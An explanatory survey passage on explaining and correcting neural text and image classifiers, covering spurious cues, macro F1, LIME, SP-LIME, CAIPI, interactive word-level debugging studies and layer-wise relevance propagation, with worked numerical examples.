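# Global explanations of neural classifiers through summaries of latent features

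## How a neural classifier uses learned features

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "pneumonia" or "healthy" for a chest X-ray. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic using examples labeled with the correct class. A network can have millions of these constants, and a person who looks at them learns almost nothing about what the network responds to.

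Most methods for explaining such models identify the words or pixels behind a single decision. Another approach explains the model as a whole. It summarises what each feature that the network computes just before its decision responds to across the training data. People can then read the summaries and switch off the features that rely on accidental patterns.

### Feature extractor and output layer

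Deep classifiers generally have two parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, the features, and an output layer weighs the features to choose a class. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, a paper on correcting text classifiers by hand, write the prediction as

**p** = softmax(**Wf** + **b**)

In one task, the classifier has to tell from a short online biography whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse. The task draws on a dataset from *Bias in Bios*, for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) gathered 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations. They took the occupation from the first sentence of each biography and gave the classifier only the rest. For example, their invented sample introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse, and the classifier has to work from what follows, including her "years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient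 support, education, and diabetes".

For this task the symbols have the following meanings:

- **f** is the list of features for one biography. The classifiers in *FIND* have 30 features, none of which can fall below zero.
- **W** holds the output weights, with one row for each class and one column for each feature. Each entry is the amount that one unit of a feature adds to the score of a class.
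- **b** holds one number for each class, the score that the class starts with before any feature counts.
- softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.
- **p** holds the two probabilities, one for surgeon and one for nurse.

In this example, a made-up classifier with three features and **b** set to zero is given Nancy Lee's biography. The last column is each feature's value multiplied by the difference between its two weights.

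| What the feature responds to | Value in **f** | Weight for surgeon | Weight for nurse | Push towards nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about operations | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Words about patient care | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| "She" and "her" | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.8 | +2.1 |

The scores are −0.1 for surgeon and 0.8 for nurse, which softmax converts to probabilities of 29% and 71%, so the classifier correctly answers "nurse". Changing the pronouns to "he" reduces the last feature to zero. The scores then become 0.8 for surgeon and −0.4 for nurse, and the classifier answers "surgeon" with a probability of 77%.

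A positive weight raises the score of its class and a negative weight lowers it, but with two classes only the difference between a feature's two weights affects the result. In a classifier of restaurant reviews in *FIND*, one feature has a weight of 0.137 for the positive class and −0.135 for the negative class, so it supports "positive". Another has weights of 0.209 and 0.385, so it raises both scores but supports "negative" because it raises that score more. The size of the difference is the strength of that support per unit of the feature's value, so a feature that often takes large values can affect the result more than its weights suggest.

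### Why features have no names

The training labels name only the classes. Training adjusts the constants until the predictions match these labels, and any set of features that achieves this will do. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that nothing requires a standard network's intermediate representations to make sense to people. The order of the features is also arbitrary. Swapping two features and their columns in **W** leaves every prediction unchanged, so "Feature 17" refers only to a position in a list.

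A person can't interpret **W** without names for the features. Once someone establishes that feature 17 responds to phrases about operations, its column shows that the classifier treats such phrases as evidence for surgeon, which a person can check. A person can go through the whole output layer of a two-class model in *FIND*, because it contains just 62 numbers (60 weights and the two entries of **b**), compared with 27,030 in the layer that computes the features.

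A classifier is harder to understand from its features and weights when it uses many features. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) examined an image classifier with 2,048 features. Participants saw pictures of five features that the model uses for some class, with their weights but without the name of the class, and chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right in 35.6% of cases, where guessing gives 33.3%. Wong and colleagues then refitted the output layer so that each class used only 20 to 30 features. This slightly reduced the model's accuracy, but the participants' success rate rose to 63.0%.

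It is also unsafe to read only the largest weights. When Wong and colleagues kept only the five features with the largest weights in a sentiment classifier with an ordinary output layer, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, close to chance. When they dropped those five and kept the others, accuracy was 91.3%. Nearly all of the evidence was spread over the many features outside the top five.

### Cues, spurious cues and spurious features

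A cue is a property of the input, such as a word, a watermark or a background. "Surgery" and "she" are both cues in Nancy Lee's biography. A spurious cue occurs with a class in the training data without being a reason for it. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes the signals behind such errors in similar terms. A spurious feature is a feature inside the network that responds to a spurious cue. Many papers use "spurious feature" for both, but a developer removes a cue by editing the data and a feature by editing the model.

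Deciding whether a cue is spurious takes judgement. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that apply this definition. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it does harm. These criteria can conflict. For example, the link between gender and nursing may well hold in next year's biographies, so it could pass the test of new data but still fail on relevance and harm. A method that asks people to judge features relies mostly on relevance and on what a person would use. More formal work, such as *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025),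 tends to define a spurious cue as one whose link to the class changes between training and test data.

A network can contain a spurious feature and still give it little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that mostly show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. The trained classifier was 73.8% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When the researchers replaced every background with plain grey, the same classifier was 93.7% accurate on the class it handled worse. When all the training images followed the pattern, accuracy was 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones.

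The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained without misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues trace the fault to the output layer, which gave the background features too much weight. The main reason to expect that switching off features can help is that the network has often already learned the useful ones. They also found an exception in an artificial dataset, where the spurious cue was far simpler than the real evidence and always matched the correct label during training.

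### Why a good test score can hide a spurious cue

Developers usually split their data at random into training data, which the classifier learns from, and test data, which they use to measure its performance. This lets them detect a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on spurious cues, because a cue that correlates with a class in the training data also correlates with it in the test data.

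Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules solve this task equally well: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. Test pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. When they moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the position.

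Their second set of pictures is an example of shifted data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In a subpopulation shift, the groups where the spurious cue fails are present in the training data but rare, like blond men in celebrity photographs. In a domain shift, the data come from a new source, such as tissue slides from a hospital whose slides were not used in training.

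The biographies show how accurate a real classifier can be when it relies on a spurious cue, in this case gender. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports that the dataset contains 17,236 female and 1,735 male nurses, and 1,972 female and 11,301 male surgeons. A rule that labels every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon would be right for 88.5% of them without using any words about medicine.

Another weakness of accuracy, the share of correct answers, is that it can be high even when a classifier misses everyone in a small class. Researchers therefore often report macro F1 instead. For the class "surgeon", precision is the share of the classifier's "surgeon" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual surgeons that it finds. The F1 of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. Suppose 95 of 100 people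 are nurses, the other five are surgeons, and a classifier always answers "nurse". Its accuracy is 95%, but its F1 is 0.97 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

Macro F1 weights the classes equally only in its final average, because precision for one class still depends on how common the others are (Opitz, 2024, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*). *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) also identifies a second formula in use under the same name. It averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, and its result is never lower than the usual formula's but can be as much as 0.5 higher. This formula would explain why one entry in *FIND* reports a macro F1 of 0.732 for class scores of 0.758 and 0.666, whose plain average is 0.712. Comparisons within *FIND* are unaffected if it used one formula throughout,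 but small differences between papers deserve caution.

Macro F1 does not expose spurious cues either. It gives surgeons and nurses equal weight, but female surgeons are still a small share of the surgeons. The surgeon-or-nurse classifiers in *FIND* scored 0.950, yet their error rates differed clearly between biographies that mention men and those that mention women. De-Arteaga and colleagues found the same kind of gap across all 28 occupations. Their simplest model, whose only input is which words occur, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones.

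Testing on shifted data, which differs from the training data, can reveal the problem. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Macro F1 was 0.853 on further posts from the same source and 0.731 on web pages about the same two subjects. A drop like this shows that something the classifiers learned did not carry over to the new data, but it does not identify the cue, and a developer may have no shifted data to test on.

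A developer who already suspects that the classifier relies on a cue can check this directly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a check that uses texts in which the cue is present but the true class contradicts it. If the classifier relies on the cue, it should predict the class associated with the cue more often on these texts than on texts without the cue. For the biographies, this would mean counting how often the classifier labels female surgeons as nurses.

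Deleting a known cue from the text is only partly effective. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles, but a network trained on the remaining text could still tell men from women 68.2% of the time, partly from words such as "husband" and "women". The gaps between men and women shrank but did not close. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) still describes reliance on spurious cues as common in text classifiers with standard training. Finding cues that nobody suspects requires examining what the model responds to.

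### Local and global explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, for example by marking the words that led to "nurse" for Nancy Lee. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour without being tied to any one input. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, define both precisely for explanations that consist of a short list of input properties. A list is a good local explanation if other inputs that share those properties with the given input very probably receive the same class. The global measure averages that probability over all inputs. In their example of a model that approves loans, a low income may be enough to explain why one applicant was refused, but predicting the model's decisions across all applicants may take both income and the debt-to-income ratio.

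A learned feature, unlike an input such as income, has no name until someone summarizes what it responds to. A summary of a single feature is still a global explanation because it covers the feature's responses across a whole dataset. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) accordingly lists accounts of single neurons among global explanations.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed 15 studies on correcting language models through explanations, and ten of them used only local explanations. Local explanations show detail, but someone has to inspect them example by example. A global explanation takes less reading but can miss finer faults. According to the survey, *FIND* worked better on obvious problems, such as gender bias, than on subtle ones, such as differences between reviews of different kinds of products.

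Correcting a classifier through its features takes three steps. First, the developer explains each feature by showing what it responds to across the training data. People then judge whether that pattern is relevant to the task and whether **W** weights it towards the right class. Finally, the developer disables the features that fail. *FIND* does this by setting their weights to zero with a masking matrix. The same steps can apply to units deeper inside a network and to the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites hidden activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary.

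## Explaining and correcting one prediction at a time, 2009 to 2019

Early text classifiers worked directly on words, so they did not need feature summaries. Many used Naive Bayes, which compares how often each word occurs in the training texts of each class. If "canadian" is twice as common in hockey emails as in baseball emails, each "canadian" in a new email doubles the odds that the email is about hockey. The classifier multiplies together the ratios for all the words in the email and the ratio of the class sizes. A person can read and change every ratio.

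Researchers first studied how to correct classifiers by hand on models that people could read. They later turned to models too opaque to read, and explained them one prediction at a time.

### Word-level feedback on Naive Bayes classifiers

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues gave 13 students printed emails from the energy company Enron. Each printout showed the folder a program had chosen for the email and an explanation, such as a list of words that counted for or against that folder. The students could suggest any correction. Of their 331 suggestions, 53% were about which words the program should use, and 12% were about how much a word should count.

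The researchers then built these suggestions into a Naive Bayes classifier as constraints, removing the words that the students had rejected and forcing the words they had endorsed to count for the right folder. On 371 other emails, this classifier did worse than one given only the corrected folder names. The gap was about 5% when the students had seen lists of keywords as explanations and about 3% when they had seen a similar email. Students often proposed obvious words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the company news folder. Some constraints also pushed the classifier's other settings to poor values.

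The same suggestions worked better when the students' word lists acted as a second classifier, which helped Naive Bayes label unsorted emails and so produced more training examples. Accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 students who got keyword explanations. It rose for seven of the 12 who got similar emails as explanations, and the average gain in that group was not statistically significant.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a mail program called EluciDebug that explained the selected message and also displayed every word the classifier used. Users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make a word count for more or less. The bars changed the formula that Naive Bayes uses for the probability of a word in a class:

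P(word | class) = (*v* + *n*) / (*V* + *N*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the training texts of the class, and *v* is a number of "virtual" occurrences, usually one, that keeps the probability above zero. *N* and *V* are the totals of *n* and *v* over all words. If a word occurs four times in the hockey emails, *v* is one, and *N* and *V* add up to 1,000, the word's probability is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If a user then drags the bar until *v* is six, the probability becomes 10/1,005, or about 1%, which roughly doubles the strength of the evidence that each occurrence of the word gives for hockey.

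Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people, who had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages about hockey and baseball. The 40 people who saw explanations and could give feedback on individual words reached an average F1 of 0.85, while the 37 who could only label messages reached 0.77. The group with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the classifier.

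But these classifiers started from only ten words. When the researchers retrained them on every word in the labelled messages, those from the group without explanations scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Members of that group had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the other group. Word-level feedback was therefore most useful as a substitute for missing labels.

### How LIME explains one prediction

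EluciDebug could display its whole model because the model was a short list of words. A classifier with learned features has no such list. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that works on any classifier, as long as someone can run it on altered inputs. They called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain the classification of one text, it proceeds as follows:

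1. Describe the text by the words it contains, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that an altered copy leaves out.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random. The number of deleted words is also random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original text. The weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between the two texts and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
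5. Fit a linear model, which gives each word a number and adds up the numbers of the words that are present. The fit minimises the squared difference between these sums and the recorded probabilities, with close copies counting for more. The model may use at most *K* words, for example ten.

The explanation is the list of these *K* words and their numbers. A positive number means the word pushed this prediction towards the class.

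In a made-up example, a classifier labels a post as being about atheism or Christianity, and LIME considers only two of its words.

| Words left in the post | Probability of "atheism" |
|---|---|
| "Posting" and "church" | 0.90 |
| "Posting" only | 0.95 |
| "church" only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

If all four versions have equal weight and the linear model includes a constant, the best fit is 0.44, plus 0.58 if "Posting" is present, minus 0.18 if "church" is present. The explanation correctly identifies "Posting" as the main reason for the answer "atheism". The linear model is still an approximation, since it gives 0.84 for the full post and the classifier gave 0.90.

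For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys them out instead of deleting words. This limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a label that no set of patches can explain. LIME's linear model can also fit badly if the classifier's behaviour is complicated even close to the input.

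Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on review classifiers that could use at most ten words for any one review, so the words that mattered were known. LIME found more than 90% of the words these classifiers used. That is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but it can't show how well LIME does on a network whose real reasons nobody knows. LIME's explanations are also uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces this uncertainty to several sources in the way LIME fits them.

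### SP-LIME and the 20 Newsgroups experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, so they proposed showing people a small set of explanations that together cover the words the model relies on most. Their method, SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), first runs LIME on every text in a collection. It then scores each word by summing its absolute weights across all the explanations and taking the square root. Finally, it selects texts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the highest total score from words not yet covered.

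Suppose every word in an explanation has a weight of 1, and "Posting" appears in 36 explanations, "God" in 25 and the name of a frequent poster in four. Their scores are 6, 5 and 2. A text with "Posting" and "God" in its explanation adds 11, so SP-LIME picks it first. A second text with the same two words adds nothing, while one with the poster's name adds 2. This greedy procedure may miss the best set, but the set it picks has a total score at least 63% as high.

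The main test used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups that is full of spurious cues. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw a curved boundary between classes, to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

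These cues are easy to overlook without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point to an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this collection without noticing the cues, and to researchers who unknowingly published classifiers with the same fault. The collection later became a standard test case, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that five of the 15 studies they surveyed used it.

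Ribeiro and colleagues built the Religion test set from 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to measure how well the classifier had learned the subject itself. They compared the original classifier with one trained after they themselves had removed many of the misleading words.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
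| Trained without many of the misleading words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who looked only at the newsgroup posts would choose the worse classifier. Crowd workers who compared explanations from both classifiers for six texts, with six words per explanation, mostly chose the better one.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people with no training in machine learning could repair the original classifier. Ten crowd workers each saw explanations of ten texts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. For each worker, the researchers deleted the marked words from the data and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. Five new workers examined each of these, which led to 50 classifiers, and a third round led to 250. None of the workers knew about the web pages.

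Average accuracy on the web pages improved over the rounds, and it improved more when SP-LIME chose the texts than when they were chosen at random. The workers deleted about 200 words along each path with SP-LIME and 157 with random texts. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes, so a path of three rounds took less than 11 minutes. The workers largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the roughly 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers.

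This is strong evidence that ordinary readers can recognise spurious words when an explanation shows them. It is weaker evidence that explanations will reveal such words in other datasets, because a cue that appears in more than a fifth of the texts is hard to miss.

### CAIPI and predictions that are right for the wrong reasons

Deleting a word removes it from every text, including those where it is useful. Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed a different correction method, CAIPI, in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*. It builds on active learning, in which a program selects the unlabelled examples most useful for training, usually those it classifies with low confidence, and has a person label them. CAIPI also shows the person its prediction and a LIME explanation.

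If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant words or pixels, the person marks them. CAIPI then makes copies of the example, keeping the label but changing the marked parts, for example by filling in random values. It adds these counterexamples to the training data and retrains the classifier. The same label now appears with many different values of the spurious cue, so the cue no longer helps predict the label.

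Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing. They added a small patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade matched the class in the training data but was random in the test data. A neural network trained on these pictures was 48% accurate on the test data. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised its accuracy to 82%, and adding more raised it above 85%.

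The researchers knew where the patches were and corrected every training picture, so this test measures how well the correction works after someone has found the cue. The simulated users in their other experiments were equally reliable. On 20 Newsgroups, such corrections led to explanations containing more of the relevant words. On a set of small coloured images, where two rules each fitted all the labels, the corrections moved one type of classifier towards the intended rule but had little effect on another, which kept using both.

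Explanations also changed how much people trusted a classifier. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of the same training session, with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% believed that the classifier had learned the correct rule. The share rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they did not. The study was small, but it suggests that people use explanations to judge how a model will behave on examples they have not seen. Such judgments are reliable only to the extent that the examples they have seen represent the rest.

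### What a sample of explanations can miss

A LIME explanation is accurate only near the input it explains. In the made-up post above, "Posting" raises the probability of "atheism" by 0.70 when "church" is present and by 0.45 without it. The explanation averages the two into one number, and the effect could differ again in a post with other words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a property can matter to the model overall without mattering near a given input, and vice versa.

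A more basic limit is that an explanation can contain only words or patches from its own input. If a cue is absent from every text a person looks at, none of the explanations will contain it. A cue that occurs in 2% of documents has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of being absent from ten documents chosen at random, and about a 13% chance of being absent from a hundred.

| Share of documents with the cue | Chance that 10 explanations miss it | Chance that 100 explanations miss it |
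|---|---|---|
| 22% (like "Posting") | 8% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the explanation lists the cue whenever it is present and that the reader recognises it at first sight. A single odd word may look like a fluke. If a cue appears in 2% of documents, the reader's chance of seeing it at least twice is below 2% with ten explanations and about 60% with a hundred.

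Reading more explanations makes a rare cue easier to find but takes longer. A 95% chance of seeing the 2% cue at least once requires reading explanations for 149 documents. At the crowd workers' pace of 3.6 minutes for ten documents, that takes about 54 minutes, which is practical for a developer. For a cue in 0.1% of documents, the same chance requires 2,995 documents and about 18 hours.

A better choice of documents can reduce this work, but the usual ways of choosing have gaps of their own:

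- SP-LIME favours words that appear in many explanations, so a rare cue has a low score and tends to come up late. Ten explanations of ten words can also never show more than 100 different words.
- Active learning often selects examples that the classifier is unsure about. A strong spurious cue makes it confident, so those examples may never reach a person.
- Some of the studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed explain only wrong predictions. A cue that still holds in the validation data mostly leads to correct ones.

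Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that the task is easier when the cue is common. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, and ten trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned it and three trusted the classifier. About half of the ten photographs contained snow, so it was hard to miss. Researchers later planted cues in training data to test whether explanations of single inputs reveal cues that nobody suspects.

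### Why editing word lists can overfit

Even when people see the right words, their edits may not improve the classifier. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, using a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. "Local" means that a person decides about one word at a time, based on the current state of the model. The participants did not see explanations of single predictions.

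In their decision study, Wu and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers whether each of 56 words was relevant to the task. Next to each word, the workers saw ten short excerpts from reviews and two scores, which supposedly estimated how well a classifier would do with and without the word. The researchers had invented the scores so that they often contradicted common sense. For "amazing", for example, the classifier supposedly scored 52 with the word and 94 without it. The workers took the scores into account, but how positive or negative a word was influenced them about three times as much. They took longer to decide when the two conflicted.

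The second study measured the effect on a real classifier. Its 25 participants were researchers and students who had taken a machine learning course or had built such models. Each received a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on 400 reviews with about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. The participants judged the 56 features that best separated the classes and removed about half of them. After each removal, the program retrained the classifier. The displayed scores were now real F1 scores, measured on a development set of 100 reviews. A separate test set of 2,500 reviews stayed hidden until the end.

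| | F1 before the edits | F1 after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The edits appeared to help on the 100 development reviews, but the gain did not carry over to other reviews. The study shows that the edits were overfitted to the development set. It does not show that they did harm, because the fall on the test set was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.230). With so few reviews, a useless edit can look good if a handful of them change class by chance. Participants could not notice this because they saw only the development score.

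People also tend to expect a classifier to improve. *No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, describes two experiments in 2020 with 180 crowd workers each. Participants generally expected some improvement even if they had given no feedback, and those who gave detailed feedback expected more improvement than others.

To find out whether their result depended on the setting, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations of a user who keeps editing until 1,000 changes in a row bring no improvement by the user's own standard. They repeated each combination of settings 100 times and varied six things:

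- whether the user went by the sentiment of a word, by the development score, or by a mixture of both
- whether the user deleted words, replaced them with longer phrases, or worked through misclassified texts
- the dataset (film reviews, tweets or email spam)
- the number of texts for training and development (500, 1,000 or 5,000)
- the type of classifier (logistic regression, support vector machine or random forest)
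- how strongly the training penalised complicated models, at four levels.

None of the three ways of judging words or the three ways of editing had a significant average effect on test F1. There was a small gain on film reviews and a loss on tweets and spam. Editing helped on average with 500 texts and hurt with 5,000, which fits the EluciDebug experiment, where word-level feedback helped a classifier that had started with ten labelled messages. Logistic regression lost accuracy, while the other two classifiers showed no significant change. The edits looked useful under a very strong penalty on complicated models, but only because the classifiers were poor to begin with.

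These results don't contradict the 20 Newsgroups experiment, because the two measured different things. Wu and colleagues took their test reviews from the same source as their training reviews, so removing a spurious cue could only have lowered the score. Likewise, the cleaned 20 Newsgroups classifier lost 5.4 points on newsgroup posts, its training source, but gained 11.7 on web pages. The study by Wu and colleagues is therefore good reason to doubt that people can tune a sound classifier word by word, but it provides little evidence about removing cues that fail on new data. It also tested no neural networks and covered only film reviews, tweets and email spam.

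Wu and colleagues suggest that tools should give people global feedback, which shows more of the model, before inviting them to change it. They also suggest that people contribute broader knowledge of the subject instead of small adjustments, and that programs treat each edit as uncertain. They did not test these proposals. EluciDebug had already offered a complete view of a model, but only for a Naive Bayes classifier with a short list of words. A year after Wu and colleagues made their proposals, *FIND* applied global feedback to neural text classifiers, which required a way to identify the words each learned feature responds to.

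## Relevance propagation and the first summaries over whole datasets, 2015 to 2019

LIME treats a classifier as a black box and runs it on thousands of altered texts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs access to the network's internal values but is quicker, because it takes one forward pass and one backward pass. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to explain image classifiers. Every value in a neural network comes from a sum of contributions from the layer before, and LRP uses these sums to trace the score of a class back to the input. It divides the score among the units of the layer below, then divides those shares again, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. A picture coloured by relevance is called a heatmap.

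### How LRP divides a value among its inputs

A unit *k* in a network takes the values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a function *g* to the result:

*x*ₖ = *g*(Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ + *b*ₖ)

In many networks *g* is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The contribution of input *j* is

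*z*ⱼₖ = *x*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ + *b*ₖ/*n*

The bias does not come from any input, so this formula splits it equally among all *n* of them. The contributions then add up to exactly the sum inside *g*. If unit *k* has relevance *R*ₖ, each input receives a part of it in proportion to its contribution:

*R*ⱼ←ₖ = (*z*ⱼₖ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ

An input usually feeds several units in the next layer, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from them. The same calculation then repeats one layer down.

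For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and −1, and no bias has contributions of 3 and −1, so its value is 2. If LRP starts at this unit, its relevance is also 2. The first input receives 3/2 of that relevance, which is 3, and the second receives −1/2 of it, which is −1. The negative relevance means the second input lowered the unit's value.

The two relevances add up to 2 again. Relevance is conserved at every unit because the fractions in the formula always add up to one, so the total relevance in each layer equals the starting value. Bach and colleagues first wrote the rule without splitting the bias, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance. Splitting the bias prevents this loss, but an input of zero can then receive a little relevance.

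The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the contributions are 3 and −2.99, and the unit has received a relevance of 2 from the layers above. The sum is only 0.01, so the inputs receive 600 and −598. These still add up to 2, but they would swamp everything else in the heatmap. The epsilon rule therefore adds a small number *ε* to the denominator:

*R*ⱼ←ₖ = *z*ⱼₖ / (*ε* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢₖ) × *R*ₖ

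With *ε* = 0.01, the inputs receive 300 and −299, which total 1, so half of the relevance is lost. The loss is much smaller when the contributions do not cancel. In the first example, the inputs receive 2.985 and −0.995, a total of 1.99. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues set *ε* to 0.0000001 in *FIND*, which makes the usual loss negligible. Bach and colleagues' version subtracts *ε* when the sum is negative, so that the denominator always moves away from zero.

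### How a convolutional text classifier computes its features

The classifiers in *FIND* are convolutional neural networks, which compute each feature from short runs of words called n-grams. Each network first replaces every word with a word vector, a list of numbers learned beforehand from a large collection of texts. Words with similar uses have similar vectors.

A filter is a set of weights that covers a fixed number of neighbouring words. *FIND* represents each word with 300 numbers, so a two-word filter has 600 weights and a bias. The network applies the filter to the first and second words, then to the second and third, and so on through the text, which gives a score for each pair. Max-pooling keeps the highest score, and ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. The result is one feature. *FIND* has ten filters each for two, three and four words, so it has 30 features.

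Here is a made-up two-word filter without a bias, applied to "She performs heart surgery daily":

| N-gram | Part from first word | Part from second word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She performs" | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "performs heart" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "heart surgery" | 0.9 | 1.5 | **2.4** |
| "surgery daily" | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The feature has the value 2.4. The other three scores had no influence on it, so LRP passes all the relevance back to "heart surgery". The word "heart" receives 0.9 and "surgery" 1.5, while "She", "performs" and "daily" receive nothing.

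Relevance shows a developer which phrase produced the feature's value, but not how the value would change if that phrase were deleted. If the biography also contained "surgical team" with a score of 2.3, that phrase would receive no relevance. Yet if someone deleted "heart surgery", "surgical team" would take its place and the feature's value would fall by only 0.1.

### Testing the relevance of words by deleting them

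Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, were the first to apply LRP to text. They trained a convolutional network with 800 two-word filters to sort posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset into all 20 discussion groups, and it was 80.19% accurate. LRP gives a relevance score to each number in a word vector, and they added these scores to get the word's relevance.

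They tested whether these relevances matched the network's behaviour by deleting words, which meant setting their vectors to zero, and classifying the posts again. They compared LRP with random deletion and with sensitivity analysis, an older method that scores each input by the squared slope of the output with respect to that input. For the unit with inputs 2 and 1, sensitivity analysis gives 2.25 and 1. These scores show that both inputs matter, but squaring removes the sign, so they don't show that the second input lowered the value.

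The same group extended the test in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016). They used 4,963 test posts of at least 100 words, deleted up to 50 words from each, and ran three experiments:

- In posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the most relevance for the correct group. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP.
- In misclassified posts, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the correct group, which should be those that counted against it. Accuracy rose most with LRP. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion here, because its lowest scores mark words that have no effect.
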